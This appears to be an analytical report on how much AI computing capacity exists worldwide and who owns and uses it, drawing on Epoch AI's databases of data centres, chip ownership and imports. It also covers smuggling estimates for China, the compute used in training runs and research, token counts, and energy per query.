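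The share therefore can't be used to check the sales total, since an error in the total would carry over into the share. The 5.2 million isn't fully independent either, because Epoch AI often uses estimates of chip ownership, some of them derived from sales, to decide which chips a building contains. (To avoid a circular argument, it leaves out ownership estimates that came from the data centres in the first place.)

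Power estimates depend much less on sales. Epoch AI puts the combined IT power of the 99 sites at 15.7 GW and their facility power at 20.4 GW. The facility figure is a rough lower limit on the world's AI data centre capacity that doesn't depend on Nvidia's prices. Chip sales implied a maximum facility demand of about 50 to 62 GW for chips sold by around September 2026, so the listed sites would account for 33% to 41% of it. This share is a little below the 46% for compute but well within the interval for that estimate.

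Epoch AI says average power use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. At that rate, the 99 sites would use between 107 and 143 TWh over a full year.

Coverage grew from 26% to 44% in under six months mainly because Epoch AI was adding sites to the database. The database's total therefore can't be used to measure how fast the world's compute is growing.

Epoch AI also keeps an older list of over 500 GPU clusters, the basis of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Its researchers collected company announcements, entries in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and papers describing AI models, then searched for each system's chips, location and starting date. They included any system that, when it first ran, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer.

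"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimated in April 2025 that its list covered 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. The list held about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced until 2025 and about 15% of the chips held by the largest companies, but it included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs that Epoch AI knew of. A list based on announcements is more complete for famous systems, so it is better for studying the largest machines than for estimating a world total.

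### Records for a single site

The largest sites have grown quickly, and five companies have held the record. Most of the entries below come from data that Epoch AI published in June 2026, when the last entry was still a projection.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
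| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,100,000 |

A line fitted to the records up to June rises 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and 80% of the starting dates to be within three months. To measure the effect of these errors, it refitted the line 1,000 times, each time changing the data at random by amounts of that size. Most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

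Later revisions show that these estimates are uncertain. In the June data, Prometheus held the record in May 2026 and was projected to reach about a million H100e by October. One listing from the autumn did not include Prometheus among the five largest sites by compute, the smallest of which had 637,000 H100e. The next listing put it in fourth place with 770,000. Epoch AI must have cut its estimate substantially and then raised it.

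The power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Both records have grown faster than the rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which found that performance doubled every nine months and power roughly every year. That study fitted its trends to systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating, from 2019 to early 2025, so it covers smaller machines and an earlier period. Its performance growth of 2.5-fold a year also lies within the range of Epoch AI's simulations, so the comparison doesn't show that growth has sped up.

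### Other trackers

Few organisations publish enough to allow a comparison. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its data centre model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The same article says that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. An outsider can repeat Epoch AI's arithmetic but may interpret the images differently.

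The two trackers don't always agree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI found New Carlisle was the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Without SemiAnalysis's inputs, outsiders can't tell whether the two differ over building sizes, opening dates or campus boundaries. The definition of a site can matter a lot. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart, with the same chip owner or operator, as one site.

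Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, uses utility documents as well as images. It cites a May 2025 paper from the Memphis utility, which was supplying 150 MW to Colossus 1 and had received a request from xAI for another 150 MW. The 300 MW total matches the power requirement *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives for the site with 200,000 chips.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by owner instead of measuring buildings. It avoids two common sources of inflated totals by separating chips that are deployed, being installed or only announced, and by counting rented chips only under their owner. It leaves out other designers' chips, such as those in Google's and Amazon's own data centres.

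### What the images miss

Satellite images are good evidence of where a large site is and when it was built, but much weaker evidence of what is happening inside. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips draw more power, but it is hard to estimate the capacity of many of those already running.

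Leaving out small sites creates a larger gap. Epoch AI includes American sites only if their planned IT power is roughly 100 MW or more, with a lower bar in other countries. It also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports more than 23 GW of data centre capacity under construction at 831 sites worldwide in September 2025, an average of about 28 MW each. Not all of that capacity is for AI, but the average shows that many projects are too small for Epoch AI's list. Chips in a rented hall inside a larger building are also hard to find.

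The images also don't show who uses the chips or for what. Companies often keep their rental agreements secret, and one site can serve several customers or train one model while running others. A finished building may contain empty racks, as the adjustment for Horinger assumes.

Future phases are the least certain part of the databases. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and it thinks completion is reasonably likely, but plans can still change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, though Epoch AI now expects the whole site to reach 2.3 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion in Abilene, and Epoch AI's data now list Microsoft as the expansion's user. One report suggests that Horinger could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but only one new building was under construction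 there in August 2026.

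## Who owns and who uses the chips

Several companies may count the same chips as their own. For example, CoreWeave might buy a chip and rent it to Microsoft, which might use it to run an OpenAI model for a paying customer. Adding together the computing power that the three companies each say they have would count that chip three times. Such chains are probably common. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and both companies supply OpenAI.

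Researchers can avoid the problem by picking one role and assigning each chip to a single company in that role. The owner is the company that bought the chip. The operator runs the data centre that houses it. The renter pays for its capacity, often for several years. The user is the developer whose models the chip trains or runs. Google is the owner, operator and user when one of its TPUs runs a Google model in a Google data centre.

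Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset covers ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute available to five leading developers, and a third dataset, *AI Chip Imports*, covers the countries where chips end up. The Users data counts the chips a developer has access to, so a rented chip counts even while it sits idle.

### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 in Memphis changed users in 2026 but kept the same chips and owner. SpaceX owns and runs the site, which has 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's own laboratory, SpaceXAI, used all of it until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month.

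In a count by owner, Colossus 1 therefore stays with SpaceX, but in a count by user it moves from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. SpaceX's two Memphis sites held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remain for SpaceXAI under Epoch AI's methodology. Adding SpaceX's 1.4 million to Anthropic's total would count Colossus 1 twice.

Google rents some of its own chips to Anthropic, and it has agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. To estimate how many chips Google's own developers can use, one has to subtract the chips Google rents out and add the ones it rents in.

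### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years. Its year-end figures are 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. These appear to be rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, which could put the 2023 figure off by up to a quarter but the 2025 figure by less than 3%.

A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, because technology companies usually quote it and because facility power would imply that OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e.

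OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. To work out which chips drew the power, Epoch AI therefore assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales outside China, after a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters. This gives about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell by the end of 2025. Including its share of the server and network, a Hopper needs about 1,453 W of IT power and a Blackwell about 2,090 W.

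One Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers together need about 4,240 W and provide 4.0 H100e. At that mix, 1.9 GW would run about 450,000 Blackwells and 660,000 Hoppers, or 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes older A100s and allows for errors in each input. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The compute that 1.9 GW can power depends heavily on the mix of chips, from 1.3 million H100e with Hoppers alone to 2.3 million with Blackwells alone. The power needed per chip is better established, at least for Hoppers. From the chip counts and power capacity that CoreWeave disclosed for 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI calculates that each chip CoreWeave added in 2024 needed 1,472 W, within about 1% of the figure used for OpenAI.

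OpenAI's spending provides a cross-check. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it would have reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by December 2025. Epoch AI's spending model combines the estimated rate with rental prices and gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. That implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is believable for a mixture of contracts. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and SemiAnalysis's surveys in August 2025 found prices equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

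The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power model gives 384,000 H100e and the spending model gives 506,000. Their agreement for 2025 is also partly a result of Epoch AI's choice to read OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power, which it made partly because this brings the result closer to the spending estimate.

Spending will probably be a worse guide to compute in 2026. If the 110,000 chips that Google is renting from SpaceX are Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour implied for OpenAI, the same monthly bill would suggest 740,000 H100e instead of 280,000.

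OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. Anthropic's models also run on other companies' clouds, but Epoch AI counts that compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. The two totals therefore don't cover quite the same things.

### Four rougher estimates

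Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI may have been biased, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half the power. Trainium2 provides about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 980 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. Together, they come to 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

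Anthropic's spending doesn't fit the memo as well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. The gap may be because much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or because Trainium chips and TPUs cost less to rent than Nvidia's. The best evidence for a total of around a million H100e comes from data centers. Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, its Mississippi site held perhaps 200,000 more, and Anthropic was also renting Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

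Estimating the compute used by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is difficult because it requires dividing up Google's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine learning capacity went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% of the running capacity, or 1.58 million H100e.

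Some outside evidence supports those guesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of shared costs in 2025 that went mainly to AI research, which is close to OpenAI's research budget. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, DeepMind's share is probably well above 46%, because the 40% leaves out the compute used to answer users' questions.

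Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, with about 1.7 million running. Epoch AI's model assigns roughly half of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's language models, and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented chips, for a total of 1.0 million. Epoch AI calls its assumption about the split "pretty rough". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it didn't say how much of the spending was for AI, so the statement doesn't settle how the AI chips were split.

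The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain of the four, because SpaceX has disclosed its chip counts. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 held 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Rented chips and smaller sites probably added about 60,000, and some of Colossus 2's second group of chips may also have been running.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million H100e running | Main evidence |
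|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | OpenAI's memo, Amazon's campuses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% | SpaceX's disclosures |

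The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were running if chips took one quarter to deploy. If they took two quarters, 12 million were running, and the same sum would be 51% of the total. But the longer lag would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, which lowers the share to about 47%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five had less than half of the world's working compute is therefore likely to be right, though the share is only slightly below half with a two-quarter lag. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's models could raise that share to half or more.

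### The companies that own the chips

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only Google and Meta are in both this group and the group of five users. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent much of their compute to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

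Nvidia doesn't publish how much each of these companies buys, but it says that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in early 2025, or about 21% of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have taken a falling share of Meta's budget in 2025, just as Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI considered that implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

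The last adjustment is for discounts. The largest buyers pay an estimated 5 to 10% less per chip, so they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than Nvidia's average customer.

The five companies own about 60% of the compute from Nvidia chips, but a higher share of all AI compute because Google has owned all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainium chips. Google will no longer own all the TPUs in 2026, since Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive indicated that the plan for 2026 was one gigawatt of these chips, which would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. That is more compute than Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

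The five companies' dominance may not keep growing either. In the quarter to January 2026, they accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, but sales to everyone else grew faster than sales to them. CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e, and Tesla reported 120,000 for training in September 2025. Dozens of smaller rental companies probably own most of the remaining Nvidia chips. Some of them take part in projects backed by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Such projects made up 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025.

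### What the rest of the compute does

If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, about 10 million of them were not available to the five developers. Google's chips outside DeepMind account for about 1.8 million of these, although Google rents some of them to Anthropic. Meta's recommender systems and other core business probably used about 0.8 million. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run the OpenAI models it sells. China had about 2 million, judging from Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, though some of them may not have been running.

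Subtracting all of this, along with Tesla's chips, leaves between 4 and 5 million H100e whose use is unknown. Epoch AI suggests that this compute is likely used by smaller language model developers and companies that run openly available language models, and for systems that handle images, sound, biology and robots. It doesn't estimate how much goes to each.

OpenAI and Anthropic are quickly taking a larger share of AI compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's compute bill would reach $50 billion in 2026, which Epoch AI calculates is three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of the previous year. Part of this money will go to higher prices, because the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May.

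Power forecasts avoid the price problem. Some analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would be roughly four times their compute a year earlier. Together they would have nearly 12 million H100e. If about 40 million H100e are sold by September 2026, about that many would be running at the end of the year, so the two companies' share would rise from 18% to around 30%.

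Growth at that pace can't last long. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

### Countries

A country's chip count also depends on whether chips are assigned by owner, location or user. A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese company uses would count toward a different country under each method.

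Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, counts AI chips by location. It combines customs records with domestic production figures, because customs records don't include chips that a country makes for itself. Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

The American share was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the data. The newsletter also reports that China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Huawei makes many of the chips in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*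 reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia by early 2026 as China's largest source of AI compute, at least on paper.

An older method estimates national shares from lists of known computing clusters. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites an Epoch AI analysis that gave the United States about 75% and China 14 to 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters is a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. China's share is still higher on that list than in the customs data, probably because the list also omits much American capacity. The customs data should be the better guide, since it doesn't depend on companies announcing their clusters.

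Customs records don't separate AI chips neatly from other goods, and the international category for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $0.4 billion a year earlier. AI servers probably explain the jump, but the total alone isn't proof. A server may also pass through several countries before anyone installs it.

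### Chips smuggled into China

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so some buyers there get them through other countries. Comparing the importer's and exporter's records of the same trade can help detect this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with chip smuggling. It is not proof, because records can also differ for legitimate reasons. For example, China may list a server made in Malaysia as Malaysian even if it arrived through a third country.

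If the whole gap were Nvidia servers at ordinary prices, it would equal roughly 90,000 H100e of older H100 servers or 170,000 H100e of Blackwell racks. Smuggled servers may cost more, which would lower both numbers.

Epoch AI's much larger estimate, which covers all smuggling routes, is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and more than the roughly 400,000 H100e that Nvidia has officially sold there since 2022 according to the ownership data. Most of the evidence comes from public indictments and press reports, and Epoch AI notes that its median is somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates, though within their ranges. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records. It counted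 only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and warned that its total was almost certainly too low.

Epoch AI's sales data already include smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to the first buyer. Smuggling therefore changes which country the chips belong to, but not the world total. In the ownership data, Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's largest customers and that most passed through server manufacturers or smaller cloud companies in Asia.

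Chinese companies also use chips outside China, which is generally legal. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, NDTV reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. If those were Blackwells, they would provide about 91,000 H100e, more than Huawei's site at Horinger. Fortune (2025) describes another case reported by the *Journal*, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to build models there on Nvidia chips and bring the models home.

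These arrangements partly explain why estimates of China's compute differ. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes compute that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total. That would be about 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with the 2 million physically in China implied by the smuggling estimate. The half-million difference roughly indicates how much Chinese companies use abroad, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling alone.

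### China's official count

The Chinese government publishes a total for what it calls "intelligent computing power", measured in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the unit doesn't specify how many bits each number has. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a total of 1,000 EFLOPS would equal about 1 million H100s if it counted 16-bit operations and about 500,000 if 8-bit.

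Even after conversion, adding China's official total to Epoch AI's world total would count many chips twice, because the sales data already include the Huawei chips and officially sold Nvidia chips in China. The official total can also include chips from makers that Epoch AI doesn't track, and it leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad. It is more useful as a check on the Chinese part of the world total, if both use the same number format, the same date and the same rule for counting installed but idle machines.

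## Adding up the work: training, experiments and inference

Counts of chips, buildings and owners show how much computing the world's AI hardware could do. Researchers can also estimate how much it actually does by adding up the operations used in training runs, the experiments that led up to them, and inference. They estimate inference by multiplying the number of tokens that models process by the operations each token takes. If companies published all these numbers, the sum would give annual AI computation without any guess about utilisation. They publish only a few, so the sum has large gaps, but it is still a useful check on estimates of chip utilisation.

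### Operations in a training run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, anyone can calculate the number of training operations. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter (stored number) that the token activates. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per active parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³, or 2.4 × 10²⁵, operations. Epoch AI used this kind of calculation for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and got 2.5 × 10²⁵, which it labels a high-precision estimate.

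If a model's size is secret, researchers estimate its training operations from the chips used and the length of the run, as OpenAI did in 2018. As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 would take about 48 days to do that many at 30% of their 8-bit peak speed, or 97 days at 30% of their 16-bit peak. Both are plausible, since xAI had the chips from February 2025 and released Grok 4 in July. At the power that Brookhaven measured for H100 servers, the run would have used between 0.3 and 0.6 TWh.

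Training cost is weaker evidence of compute. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Anthropic spent $40 million at $2 per chip-hour, it would have bought 20 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% of an H100's 16-bit peak. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI had even less information about Claude Opus 4, so it reasoned from the likely scale of related models and calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ speculative.

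The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, a training run in mid-2026 would have taken roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. No public estimate that large had appeared by July 2026. Developers may have stopped disclosing enough to support one, or growth may have slowed, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

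Even the Grok 4 training run would take up a small share of the world's AI chips. Spread over a year at 30% utilisation, it would occupy about 26,000 H100s, while OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

### The research around the final run

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments before a final training run. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The evidence covered only one company until January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending as they went public.

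*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares each company's R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the models it released. The paper shifts the dates by a quarter because developers pay for the research months before a release.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
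| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total spending comes from company documents (or, for OpenAI, press reports), but the cost of the final runs is mostly an estimate:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, at a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations would then cost between $12 million (at 35% and $1.50) and $56 million (at 15% and $3.00). Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because much of the time is spent generating these attempts. Their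 main text gives 5 to 20% for this stage but their appendix gives 1 to 10%, a discrepancy that would noticeably change the estimates for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on its video generator, Hailuo, and the cost of training one version could be anywhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is too low because the total still includes the research on Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, because its figure covers only payments to outside providers and omits the cost of any hardware the company owned.

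Companies behind the leaders might need less research because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. It is hard to estimate from three companies what share of research budgets goes to final runs across the industry, but nothing here suggests that it is as high as half for any company.

These are shares of spending, and the final runs' shares of operations are probably higher. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than final runs, so each chip-hour does less arithmetic. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would correspond to about 18% of the operations. At a third of the utilisation, it would be 24%. Estimating a developer's total research computation would mean multiplying the computation of its known training runs by between four and ten, which would still leave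 out models that have no compute estimate.

### Operations per token

Inference compute is the number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token. Kimi K2.6, the open model that Epoch AI used to estimate the world's inference capacity, activates 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter, the arithmetic on those parameters comes to 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

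The model must also compare each new token with the text before it. This step, called attention, takes more computation as the text gets longer. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the sum is roughly as follows.

| Part of the request | Operations |
|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens, active parameters | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Reading 8,000 tokens, attention | about 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Writing 1,000 tokens, active parameters | 0.6 × 10¹⁴ |
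| Writing 1,000 tokens, attention | about 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total | about 8 × 10¹⁴ |

The attention figures are inferred from Epoch AI's computing times. The total is eight times Ostrovsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations for a chatbot answer, mainly because the prompt is long. A chat with 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens would take about 4.5 × 10¹³ operations on the active parameters, about half of Ostrovsky's figure.

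Tokens already in a server's cache take much less computation than new ones. For the median request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, with 88,000 tokens of input, a server that had cached 98% of the input would do about one-fortieth of the arithmetic on the active parameters that it would do if it read everything again. Attention over the long history narrows the difference, but it remains large. The number of output tokens also varies, because many models write a long chain of hidden "reasoning" before the visible reply. Hidden tokens take the same computation as visible ones.

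### Published token counts

By May 2026, Google claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, or about 3 quadrillion a month. The figure very likely combines input and output. In October, Google gave a narrower count of 32 billion tokens per minute, or about 530 million per second, for the interfaces through which developers use its own models, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. This count excludes uses such as the AI summaries in Google Search. China's National Data Administration put national use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025, or about 350 million per second.

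The widest estimate is from Exponential View, a research newsletter, which puts all providers together at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter.

| Count | Tokens per second | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| All providers | about 5 billion | Exponential View's estimate for the world |
| Google, all products | 1.2 billion | Search summaries, apps and developers; very likely input and output |
| Google, developer interfaces | 0.53 billion | Google's own models only, October 2026 |
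| China | 0.35 billion | National daily average, mid-2025 |
| Meta's employees | 0.02 billion | 60 trillion in a month; input and output |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count tokens twice. None of the counts separates fresh input, cached input, visible output and reasoning, so an analyst who wants output alone has to assume a ratio of input to output. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, which means about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens per second are output. With 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output, which is typical of coding agents, the figure is 46 million.

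Token counts have also grown much faster than inference capacity. Google's total and Exponential View's both rose about tenfold in a year, while inference capacity grew a little over threefold by Epoch AI's estimate in May. Google's developer count rose more slowly, quadrupling in the year to October, according to ETV Bharat's Kannada-language report *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). Providers can serve more tokens from the same chips by using smaller models, better software and more caching. Token counts can therefore rise tenfold with a much smaller rise in operations, which makes them a poor guide to the growth of AI computation.

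### How much capacity the tokens account for

Suppose Kimi K2.6 had produced all 5 billion tokens per second, in requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. It would have handled about 560,000 requests per second. At 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per request, that is 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, only 1.4% of the combined peak of about 3.2 × 10²² for the 16 million H100e probably running at the end of 2025.

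Epoch AI's estimate of what real chips can deliver leads to a similar answer. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's compute. On that estimate, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, or 500 million for prompts of 128,000 tokens. The world's 5 billion tokens would take about 3% of their capacity in the first case and 8% in the second.

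Several things probably explain why the share is so small. Chips also do training, experiments and recommendations, none of which appear in token counts. The largest commercial models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is, and OpenAI sells it at 7.5 times the price per output token. Assuming a model five times as large would raise the share from 1.4% to 7%. Search summaries probably run on smaller models, which would lower it. Both calculations also assume that every chip always has a full load of requests, which no provider achieves.

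Demand could still exceed supply. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% used AI daily in a 2025 survey. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens these daily users would need if they all used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees averaged around a million output tokens a day each. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. At those rates, demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000-token prompts, the upper end is eight times what the Blackwells could supply.

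### Energy per query

A similar sum works for electricity. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh. Google's figure covers the chips, the rest of the server, idle spare machines and cooling, but not training. If a small number of very long requests use much of the energy, the median is also lower than the average, and multiplying it by the number of prompts would give too low a total.

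The Kimi K2.6 example gives a third figure, for a server that is always full. After adjusting for real test results, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 B200s generates about 400,000 output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts. The rack draws at most about 211 kW, including its share of network and cooling power, so a request with 1,000 output tokens uses about 0.15 Wh. The same request would use about 0.5 Wh with a 25,000-token prompt and about 6 Wh with a 128,000-token prompt. A coding agent that took 50 steps and reprocessed a 128,000-token prompt at each one would use about 300 Wh, as much as 500 short chatbot messages. Caching would greatly reduce this.

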